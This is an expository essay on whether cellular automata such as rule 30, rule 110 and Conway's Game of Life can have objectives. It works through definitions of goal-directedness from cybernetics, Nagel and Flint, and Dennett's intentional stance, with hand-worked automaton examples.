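# Can a cellular automaton have an objective? Simple programs, complex behaviour and the intentional stance

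## Cellular automata and four senses of "objective"

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together by the same local rule. This rule is a table that gives a cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The mathematician John von Neumann devised the first cellular automaton around 1950, while looking for a machine that could make an exact copy of itself. Each of his cells had 29 possible states, but later automata have as few as two. A few of these simple programs behave so intricately that observers describe their patterns as travelling, eating and dying.

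Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program this small could really have an objective, or whether people only find it useful to speak as if it did. Some of the disagreement is about the programs, but a good part of it is about the word "objective", which has at least four senses.

### Rule 30 by hand

The simplest interesting automata consist of a single row of cells, each black or white (1 or 0), where a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and the colours of the cells to its left and right. Three cells of two colours allow 2³ = 8 arrangements, so a complete rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed all of them in the 1980s, gave each a number by reading its eight answers as a binary numeral. This is rule 30:

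| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is 30 in binary (16 + 8 + 4 + 2). A one-line formula does the same work as the table:

new cell = left XOR (self OR right)

Here OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Starting from one black cell, the first five steps go like this:

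```
step 0   0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 3   0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0
step 4   0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
step 5   1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The middle cell turns white at step 2, for example, because it and both its neighbours were black at step 1, and the table's entry for 111 is 0. As the triangle grows, regular stripes form on its left side, while much of the rest looks random, including the column straight down the middle, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the first billion cells of that column comprise 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white cells, with no sign of a repeating cycle.

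### Complex behaviour without a complex rule

Complicated behaviour does not require a complicated rule. The 256 rules all have tables of the same size, but they behave very differently. Wolfram sorted them into four classes by how they behave from random starting rows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* has examples of each. Under rule 254 the whole row soon turns black. Rule 108 settles into fixed or repeating stripes. Rule 30 goes on looking random, and rule 110 produces small structures that keep their shape as they move along the row and collide.

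Rule 150 is a closer comparison, since its table differs from rule 30's in only two of the eight entries. In arithmetic, with *p*, *q* and *r* for the left, middle and right cells, rule 150 is *p* + *q* + *r* (keeping only the remainder after division by 2), and rule 30 is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr*. Without the product term, the behaviour is easy to predict. From one black cell, rule 150 produces a regular nested figure, and there is a formula for the column just beside its centre. Counting the starting row as the first, the *n*th cell in that column is white if *n* written in binary ends in an even number of zeros, and black if it ends in an odd number. One million ends in six zeros in binary, so the millionth cell is white. Working this out requires only the twenty binary digits of one million, while running the rule directly would take about a trillion cell updates.

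Nobody has found anything comparable for rule 30. Wolfram tried neural networks and many statistical tests on its centre column without success. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives a more exact comparison, using machines that have a fixed number of internal states and read the binary digits of *n* from the lowest upwards. Such a machine can produce the rule 150 column with four states, but it would need at least 8,191 to produce just the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column.

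Wolfram calls a system of this kind *computationally irreducible*: no method can find out what it will do with significantly less work than running it. He suspects that rule 30 is irreducible but has no proof. In 2019 he offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least on the order of *n* steps of work. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that if the starting row has finitely many black cells, and at least one, no column ever settles permanently on a single colour. Nobody has ruled out longer repeating cycles. Running rule 30 is therefore the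 only known way to learn what it does, but someone could still find a shortcut.

### Rules that can run any program

In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) states rule 110 in two clauses: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides are 1. All other cells stay the same. Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation by showing how to make it imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of instructions.

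The program goes into the starting row. A central stretch of cells encodes the tape, a repeating pattern to its right encodes the instructions, and a repeating pattern to its left sends in moving structures that the computation needs. Rule 110 is then applied as usual, and collisions between the moving structures carry out the steps of the program. The string 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine would eventually halt. The simulation's running time grows only polynomially with that of the original machine.

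A rule that can do this is *universal*, and universality limits prediction. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will halt. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every starting row of rule 110, whether that string of fourteen cells will ever appear. One can still run any given row for a thousand steps and check whether the string appears in that time.

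Universality means only that suitable starting rows exist, so we can't infer from it what happens from any particular row. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Cook's construction works only from starting rows of a prescribed form. Rule 30 may or may not be universal. Wolfram expects that it is, but the rule lacks the orderly moving structures that Cook used to build his computer.

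### The Game of Life and the glider

The best-known cellular automaton runs on a flat grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway invented it, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, made it famous. Its two states go by the names "live" and "dead", and the whole rule is this:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. With any other number it dies.
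- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Otherwise it stays dead.

The biological words are only labels for black and white, but the behaviour encourages them. Five live cells in the right arrangement make up the glider:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
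. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

After four ticks the same shape appears one cell further down and one to the right, and it keeps moving this way forever if nothing gets in its way. Only the arrangement moves, because the cells stay where they are and switch on and off. At tick 4, only one of the five original positions is live.

Small starting patterns in Life can develop for a long time and in surprising ways. The five-cell R pentomino takes 1,103 ticks to settle down and releases six gliders. A seven-cell letter H disappears on the sixth tick, but moving its middle cell up by one gives a figure that carries on for 173. Life is also universal. Its patterns can store data, carry signals and act as logic gates, and Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine out of them. In principle, then, the grid could contain a pattern that plays chess, an example the philosopher Daniel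 Dennett has often used.

### Four things an "objective" can be

Gardner reports that Conway experimented for a long time to find a rule that met three requirements: no starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows without limit, some patterns should nevertheless seem to, and some simple patterns should change for a considerable time before they die out, freeze or fall into a loop. These requirements were an objective in the most ordinary sense, *what a maker wanted*. This objective is a fact about Conway, and nobody could infer it from the grid with any confidence. An objective of this kind can also exist before any system that fulfils it. Abbott points out in *Emergence Explained* that engineers write requirements before they design the system that is to meet them.

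A selection process can supply an objective in place of a maker. Researchers have used genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the best performers in each generation, to look for rules that turn a row all black if it started with more black cells and all white if it started with more white. Nothing in this process literally wants anything, but a criterion determines which rules survive. The criterion does not guarantee success, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry cites a proof by Land and Belew that no cellular automaton can do this task without error. Many other automata have no maker's objective. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that he built only a few of the book's automata for particular purposes, and that the great majority came out of his survey of the simplest rules. Rule 30 was later used to generate random numbers in Wolfram's software, but that purpose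 belonged to the rule's users.

People also call something an objective when it is *a condition the behaviour reliably brings about*. This sense doesn't depend on who made the system or what is inside it. The condition can't be just any state or cycle the system ends up in, though, or every finite automaton would have an objective. A row of *n* cells joined at the ends to form a ring has only 2ⁿ possible states, and the rule fixes which state follows which, so some state must eventually recur, and from then on the ring repeats the same cycle for ever. Even rule 30 does this, although its cycles are long. For the ring sizes Wolfram tested, their length grew roughly as 2 to the power 0.63*n*. The interesting cases are those in which a wide range of starting states lead to the same outcome and the system returns to it after a disturbance. A state or cycle into which many starting states lead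 is called an *attractor*.

An *as-if goal* is one that an observer ascribes to a system because it helps to predict what the system will do. Someone facing Dennett's chess-playing pattern could in principle work out its next move cell by cell, but would do far better to assume that it is trying to win and look for a good move. An observer who ascribes a goal for this reason is not claiming anything about what the system is like inside. If a system is irreducible, so that the cell-by-cell calculation has no shortcut, a goal that gave even rough predictions would be useful, but irreducibility does not imply that such a goal exists. For example, saying that rule 30 "tries to look random" does not help to predict the colour of the next cell.

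The last sense is the *intrinsic goal*, which a system has whether or not anybody finds it useful to say so. The term covers two ideas. In the first, the system represents its goal, meaning that some part of it stands for the state to be reached and guides what the system does, as when a chess program stores a score for each position and picks the move that leads to the highest. In the second, the system has something at stake, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar and would starve without it. A chess program meets the first description but seemingly not the second, and the bacterium may well meet only the second. Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions, if either, makes a goal real.

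Life and rule 110 are universal, so with the right starting configuration they can run any program that stores a target and steers towards it. The smallness of a rule therefore does not settle whether an automaton could have an intrinsic goal. Anyone who holds that none could needs either an argument that also applies to the same program on an ordinary computer or a reason why the grid makes a difference.

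### The rule, the grid and the pattern

It also matters what is supposed to have the objective. The rule is one candidate, but it is a table that does not change with the starting row or as the automaton runs. Suppose one starting row makes rule 110 search for a proof of some theorem, and another makes it search for a counterexample. Both searches use the same table, so the table cannot explain the difference in aim.

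That difference does appear if the candidate is the whole running grid, which includes the rule, a particular starting configuration and everything that follows from them. The remaining candidate is a pattern inside the grid, such as a glider or the chess player, which may collide with other patterns. People who talk about Life in terms of purposes usually have patterns in mind. Patterns are also the hardest candidates to pin down, because the update rule is defined only for cells, and an observer has to decide where one pattern stops and the next begins.

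Under rule 254, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour is black. On a ring of 100 cells, a single black cell becomes three, then five, and within 50 steps the whole ring is black. If forty cells are then repainted white, they turn black again. The running ring has the objective of being black if an objective is a condition that the behaviour reliably brings about, because every starting state except the all-white one leads there. It has no objective in the sense of something a maker wanted, because rule 254 is just one entry in a complete list of 256.

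Whether the ring has an as-if goal is more arguable. "It wants to be all black" predicts the outcome, but the rule does too, in about as many words, and it also gives every step on the way, so talk of wanting adds very little here. The ring seems to have no intrinsic goal, because no group of cells represents the all-black state and steers the others towards it, and it is hard to see what the ring would lose by staying white. If an engineer chose the same ring for an alarm, so that one tripped sensor would light a hundred lamps, it would have a maker's objective even though its rule table was unchanged.

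## Describing what a system does and describing what it aims at

We can describe a ring of cells under rule 254 by saying "a cell turns black if it or a neighbour is black" or "the ring wants to be all black". The first is a *behavioural description*, which states what the system does, or would do, without mentioning aims or beliefs. The second is an *intentional description*, which explains behaviour by what a system wants and believes. Since the 1940s several philosophers and engineers have tried to define goals in purely behavioural terms. If one of these definitions worked, saying that a system wants something would be shorthand for certain facts about its behaviour, and anyone could find out whether a cellular automaton has an objective by studying how it runs.

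### What talk of aims adds

Someone who aims at something can fail to achieve it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), describes a patient with a damaged cerebellum trying to drink a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills, though the patient is still trying to drink. A description of behaviour alone cannot capture this kind of failure. If a cell under rule 254 stayed white beside a black neighbour, we would have been wrong about the rule, but the cell would not have failed at anything.

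A system can aim at something that does not exist. In 1918 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry gave the example of an organism hunting for a pin. The organism is not hunting for any particular pin, and it can keep searching where there are none. By contrast, "The glider hit the block" can only be true if there was a block.

An aim also depends on how we describe its object. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. This keeps the light around them roughly constant and probably also keeps them away from predators. Suppose that the depth with the right light is always the depth with the fewest predators. A report of where the plankton are would then be true whichever way it described that depth. But "they are trying to keep the light constant" could be true without "they are trying to avoid predators" being true, and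 vice versa. An experimenter could test which is true with a lamp. If the plankton followed the light into water full of predators, light was the goal, even though the habit may have evolved because it helped them avoid predators.

A claim about a system's aim is partly a claim about situations that have not come up. A rule table, which only describes behaviour, also covers those situations. But an aim also implies that the system's route will change with the circumstances while the outcome stays the same. A cat that wants a mouse, for example, will go left or right depending on which way the mouse goes.

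### An eater meets a glider

The Game of Life has a pattern called an eater, seven live cells that do not change when left alone. Here a glider, moving down and to the right, arrives at the eater's upper left corner:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
..#.....   .#......   ..#.....   ........   ........
#.#.....   ..##....   ...#....   ..#.....   ........
.##.....   .###....   .#......   ........   ........
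....##..   ...###..   .....#..   ....##..   ....##..
....#.#.   ....#.#.   ...##.#.   ....#.#.   ....#.#.
......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.
......##   ......##   ......##   ......##   ......##
```

One can describe this cell by cell. Take the eater's corner, the cell nearest the glider. At tick 0 it has two live neighbours, so it stays live. Two cells beside it come to life at tick 1, giving it four live neighbours, so it dies at tick 2. By then three of its neighbours are live, so it comes back to life at tick 3. The only other remaining change is that the last stray cell, which has no live neighbours, dies. A similar account of all 56 cells in the picture could cover everything that happens without the words "eater" and "glider".

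A description by function is much shorter. A bridge forms between the two patterns, overcrowding kills the bridge and removes cells from both patterns, the eater repairs itself, and the remains of the glider die out. This description identifies two things that keep their identity while their cells change. It also introduces a standard, because "repair" implies a shape the eater is supposed to have. Someone building a machine in Life can use this description to put eaters where stray gliders would do damage, without following individual cells.

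Saying that the eater eats the glider and heals because it wants to survive adds nothing to the functional description of the collision in the picture, and it suggests wrong predictions for other cases. If the glider comes in from the same direction on a path one column further to the right, the two patterns destroy each other, and the grid is empty six ticks after the last moment before contact. The eater also disappears if we delete its corner cell by hand with no glider nearby. This is the cell that it "repaired" at tick 3, but now it doesn't grow back, and the other six cells fall apart, leaving nothing after six ticks.

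The reason is visible at tick 2. The corner came back to life because it had three live neighbours, and one of them was left over from the collision with the glider. So even "the eater repairs itself" is a slight overstatement, since the repair uses debris that the glider helped to make.

Someone who thinks the eater wants to survive could answer that it does, but is bad at it. This is coherent, but we can't use an aim to predict anything if we keep ascribing it whatever happens. Dennett calls predicting a system by its physical laws the *physical stance*, predicting it by what its parts are for the *design stance*, and predicting it by what it wants the *intentional stance*.

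### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted a notion of purpose that would apply equally to animals and machines. They proposed to look only at the outside events that modify an object (its input) and the changes it produces in its surroundings (its output), ignoring what it is made of. They called an object's behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though clockmakers build it for a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition.

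The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. The homing torpedo corrects its course this way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast to correct once it has begun, so it is purposeful but not teleological.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to nearly every step of the argument in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* had defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a static object would be "behaving" whenever other things moved around it. Its definition of a goal was just as loose. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Day would have reached a final condition with a definite relation to an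 event, so its running would count as purposeful. The same would be true of a roulette wheel with a weight on one side. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on the purposes of the people who use it.

In a reply the same year, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. But they conceded his point about the roulette wheel and revised their classification so that a weighted wheel and a compass needle could count as purposeful, though passive. This makes the view consistent, but a compass needle does much the same thing as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

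The feedback definition is also hard to apply to automata. Its first criterion is whether the object supplies its own energy, and the cells of an automaton have no energy. A later criterion is whether the distance from the goal controls the behaviour. The ring under rule 254 gets closer to all black, but no part of it measures the remaining distance, and each cell responds only to its neighbours. We had to look at the rule to notice this, which a purely behavioural method was supposed to make unnecessary.

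### Many starting points, one outcome

Later definitions no longer required a signal from the goal. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel looked for two properties instead, in an account that Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* examines in detail. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths, and *persistent* if the system adjusts when something threatens to push it off course. The standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change the rate at which they remove water and the muscles change the rate at which they release it.

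Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* states a similar idea precisely enough to test on a grid. An *optimizing system* is one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while it is running, the program still arrives at the same answer, whereas very few computer programs would recover from such a change.

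The definition excludes a set of billiard balls in motion, because displacing one changes where they all come to rest, so they have no target that they still reach after a disturbance. It also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit if nudged. A bottle with a cap on does not qualify either, because the water starts inside and does not return if it gets out, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A growing tree qualifies, because it keeps growing towards full size after losing a branch or even its trunk. No separate part of the tree does the optimizing, and Flint deliberately leaves aside whether optimization requires an intention.

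### Rule 254 passes and rule 30 does not

A ring of 20 cells has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. As on the ring of 100 cells, rule 254 takes every state except the empty ring to "all on". It also undoes any damage that leaves at least one cell on, here within ten steps. The ring is therefore an optimizing system by Flint's definition, with "all on" as its target and every other state except the empty ring as its basin.

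Rule 30 behaves quite differently on the same ring. The most obvious targets are the three states that never change: the empty ring and the two striped states in which on and off alternate. Hardly any other states lead to them. A cell's new state is left XOR (self OR right), so the next state is all off only if every cell's left neighbour equals (self OR right). If any cell is on, its left neighbour must then be on as well, and so must the next, all the way round. Only the empty ring and the full ring therefore turn into the empty ring. No state turns into the full ring, because that would take a pattern repeating every three cells, and 20 is not a multiple of three. Working backwards from a striped state in the same way gives only that state itself. Exactly four of the more than a million starting states ever reach an unchanging state, and if we flip a single cell of a striped ring, the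 stripes never return.

On this definition the dull rule has a goal but rule 30 does not, at least if the goal must be a state of rest. A complex system can still have a goal, since a tree is complex and meets the definition. Complexity and having a goal are independent, so the intricacy of rule 30's behaviour is no evidence that it is aiming at anything.

However, a target can have many members, which leaves a loophole. The other 1,048,572 starting states of the rule 30 ring all end in cycles. Wolfram's estimate of how cycle length grows with ring size gives about 6,000 states for 20 cells, less than one per cent of the total. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, notes that attractors typically contain only a very small fraction of the possible states. Someone could therefore name "the states that recur" as rule 30's target. Rule 30 would fully meet the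 test, because the ring reaches these states from every start and returns to them after every disturbance.

To exclude this, the definition needs to specify what makes a target small. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which adapts Flint's definition to Conway's grid, leaves this open but suggests counting the states in the target or measuring the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Program length seems the better choice, because specifying "every cell is on" takes a shorter program than listing thousands of irregular rows. But "the states that recur under rule 30" also takes only a short program, so we would have to forbid describing the target in terms of the rule that produces it.

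The same essay classes the eater as an optimizing system. It classes the glider, which does not regain its path after a disturbance, as something like a satellite. The essay tests a pattern by changing its surroundings instead of its cells. An eater passes if the surroundings contain only gliders heading towards it, because only the eater is left on the grid. The gliders must be on the right path, though, as the collision one column over shows, so the result depends on which surroundings are chosen. The essay originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system too, because a few scattered cells added to it die out. A later correction removed this example, because every finite pattern is robust in the same way if the stray cells are far enough away.

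### Is a ball in a bowl aiming at the bottom?

A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push, so it is plastic and persistent, and it passes Flint's test. Nagel himself conceded that if such cases counted, the concept would apply to nearly every process and be superfluous. Bedau's *equilibrium problem* is to find a condition that excludes marbles and pendulums but not kidneys and woodpeckers.

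Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent of each other, and Bedau tests several versions of this requirement. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since its length changes with the temperature. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet under it. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must depend on how the system is put together. In a steam engine, for example, the balance disappears if someone disconnects the governor. But a marble in a bowl also meets this condition, because it loses its tendency to return if someone smashes the bowl.

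The last version requires the causal connection to be complicated. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a second pendulum and swings over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, while the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of its rubber band. Just as Rule 30 showed that a system can be intricate without settling on a target, this example shows that making a pendulum's mechanism more complicated does not make its resting place a goal.

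Flint counts the ball in the valley as an optimizing system and treats optimization as a matter of degree. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed is changed, but it can handle little else, and a barrier stops it. If we add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system can deal with barriers too. The robot also has what Flint calls *retargetability*, meaning that a tiny change to its memory would make it take the ball somewhere else, whereas a tiny change to the ball or the valley generally wouldn't change where the ball ends up.

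This seems to me the most useful distinction for automata, and under it the rule 254 ring clearly belongs with the ball. Every starting pattern except the empty ring ends with all cells on, because the target is not stored in the cells. To change the target, we would have to change the rule, for example to rule 128, under which a cell stays on only if it and both neighbours are on. That changes six of the eight entries in the table. By contrast, *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* points out that a Turing machine built in Life gives a different result under the same rule when its input tape holds different symbols. The essay adds that this may be a drawback, since anything in the surroundings that alters the tape also alters the target.

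Another reply restricts which attractors count as goals. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) describes a goal as a *far-from-equilibrium* attractor, which a system can hold only while energy or matter flows through it. A marble at rest needs no such flow, so its resting state doesn't count as a goal. But the whirlpool in a draining bath seems to meet the definition, because it lasts only as long as water keeps arriving, and few people would say that it has a goal. It is also unclear how to apply the restriction to a cellular automaton, which has no energy to take in.

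Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's dynamics is enough to give it a goal, and that the marble has none because its movement benefits no one. If an animal kept its balance by means of an organ containing a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would now contribute to a goal, because balance is good for the animal. If Bedau is right, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal. We also need to know which things have interests of their own, and Bedau offers no full theory of that. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, keep the idea that goals are attractors, but tie them to the activity by which an organism maintains itself. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach refuses to equate goals with attractors at all, and holds that goals belong to systems that are at least minimally intentional.

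The search for a dividing line may also rest on a mistake. Okasha observes that Nagel and others assumed they could already tell which processes are goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those judgements. This presupposes that the judgements track an objective category in nature. If people instead project goals onto some processes and not others, the marble may be excluded only because nobody is inclined to see it as having a goal, and no definition will reproduce the boundary.

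Someone willing to give the marble a goal still has to say which goal it is, and this was also the problem with the plankton. The rule 254 ring's end state can be described as "all on" or as "all cells alike". The second target includes both the full ring and the empty one, so its basin contains every state, and the ring becomes uniform again whichever cells are flipped. With the plankton, an experimenter could use a lamp to distinguish between the two candidate goals. With the ring, we already know what happens from all 1,048,576 states, and the two descriptions differ only for the empty ring, which stays empty. That would be a failure if the goal were "all on" but not if it were "all cells alike", and nothing the ring does shows which goal it has.

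## Dennett's intentional stance and the chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett starts from the observer, asking when it is useful to treat a system as if it wanted something. He then argues that when this works, the regularities behind the success are real features of the world. If he is right, a large enough pattern in the Game of Life could want to win at chess in much the same sense as a person can. No one has yet found anything that Rule 30 would want in this sense, despite its intricate behaviour.

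### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. One method, the physical stance, is to trace the input energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of work, so people mostly reserve it for breakdowns, such as when the computer won't respond because it is unplugged or flooded.

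Someone who knows the program can work through its instructions by hand and reach the same move. This is the design stance, which ignores what the parts are made of and assumes that each works as designed, so the prediction fails if a part breaks. The parts may be as large as a routine for generating strategies or as small as a switch.

A player who takes the intentional stance ignores the program too. He works out the best move, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. This assumes that the machine is working and also that its program is well designed, since a badly designed one may make a move that no sensible opponent would consider. In most positions he can't single out one move this way, but Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that the stance usually rules out about nine in ten legal moves.

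Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict a thing's behaviour from the intentional stance. We first treat it as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, which is roughly every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available, and what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival and food. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs are true. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we don't need to have studied mice in mazes to predict that it will go to the cheese.

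A successful prediction of this kind does not explain the mechanism. In 1971 Dennett compared intentional language to a loan. A theorist who describes part of a brain as receiving a message has assumed a reader clever enough to understand it, and must eventually repay the loan by explaining how machinery does the reader's work. "It took the rook because it wants to win" may be an excellent guide to the computer's next move, but it doesn't explain how circuits find good moves.

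Dennett at first thought it misplaced to ask whether the computer really wants to win, because an opponent makes the same predictions whether he talks of the machine's desires or its "goal-specifications". Ten years later he went further, arguing that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense and there is no further fact to discover. In the terms used earlier, an as-if goal that predicts behaviour well enough is simply a goal. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle reject this.

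### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett tests whether so broad a definition includes everything by applying it to the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. But we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance has given us no new prediction.

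Many patterns in the Game of Life are like Dennett's lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is without learning anything new about what it will do. For example, a block of four live cells never changes on an otherwise empty grid, because each cell has exactly three live neighbours. Saying that the block "wants to stay as it is" gives the right prediction, but we can already predict that from the rules.

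Dennett excludes the lectern but refuses to divide the remaining cases into real believers and things that are merely convenient to describe as believers. These cases include clams and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best one, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. The intentional stance works here, though only a little and perhaps for the wrong reasons.

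The thermostat is about the simplest system Dennett thinks worth discussing. He grants it around six beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, and fewer desires. Even this is too much, he adds, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so all it can really "believe" is that something or other is too low.

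He then imagines engineers improving it. They add an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is chilly. They also let it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest dealer. With each addition the device becomes less suitable for any other job, and its inner states become more definitely about the temperature of this room. Dennett sees no moment in this process at which genuine beliefs suddenly appear.

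John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ascribed beliefs more sparingly. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) gives a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. His rules are that a machine's beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with what it observes, and make its behaviour a rational way of reaching its goals. If several sets of beliefs explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the smallest. We should therefore ascribe no beliefs to a stone, because they wouldn't help explain anything it does.

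McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand one thermostat, but the same three beliefs and one goal fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, which physiology alone would give us no reason to group together, so "it wants food" captures something that no single mechanism does. A particular thermostat seems to fail this test because its switch does the same thing every time, though thermostats as a class may pass because their mechanisms differ.

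Ascribing beliefs to a machine can also help people repair it. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither did; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Asking what each part believed gave him a short list of places to look, even though the physics of the system was well understood.

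### Machines that know their own physics

In an unpublished draft, *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), McCarthy had already applied this idea to Conway's grid. He imagined several computers built from Life cells. Each knows the rule and the complete starting configuration, so it could in principle simulate its whole world. Each also has goals that require it to cooperate and compete with the others. McCarthy thought it evident that, to cooperate and compete well, the computers would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another.

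A computer inside the grid simulates the grid more slowly than the grid runs, so it can never catch up with the present. The 1979 version explains why no mathematical method could remove this limit in general. If a method could forecast every Life configuration, a robot could use it to forecast its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy mentions easy exceptions, such as configurations that never change and single gliders, but other robots would not be among them.

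Dennett acknowledged that he had no proof that robots must think about each other's aims. But a robot that refused to do so would have to predict its rivals by a method guaranteed to finish too late. It also could not deduce their psychology from the rule alone, because Life allows infinitely many robot designs. It would need to know something about how the others were built, or watch how they behaved.

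### When a pattern is real

The intentional stance can succeed only if the behaviour has some order to exploit. *Real Patterns* asks when such order is real, and begins with six pictures. Each starts as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black squares. Dennett's program then corrupts some of the dots at random. In one picture the squares are almost perfect, in two others a quarter of the dots are wrong, and in the last the noise hides the squares completely.

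Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the cleanest one as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots" takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing shorter than the series itself will reproduce it.

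The saving shrinks as the noise grows. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so nine exceptions take 90 bits, but 225 would take 2,250, far more than the picture itself. A more efficient code numbers all the ways of choosing 225 dots out of 900 and sends only the number of the right one, which takes about 725 bits. The squares therefore still pass the test, narrowly, when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, even this code saves little or nothing.

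We often don't need an exact copy. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but each prediction takes him more work. Suppose Jones is right 75 per cent of the time and Brown 95 per cent, and they bet a pound a time at even odds. After 100 bets Brown is £90 ahead. If Jones can place 200 bets in the same time, he is £100 ahead. Jones's profit shows that his pattern is real, though Brown may call it a mere appearance.

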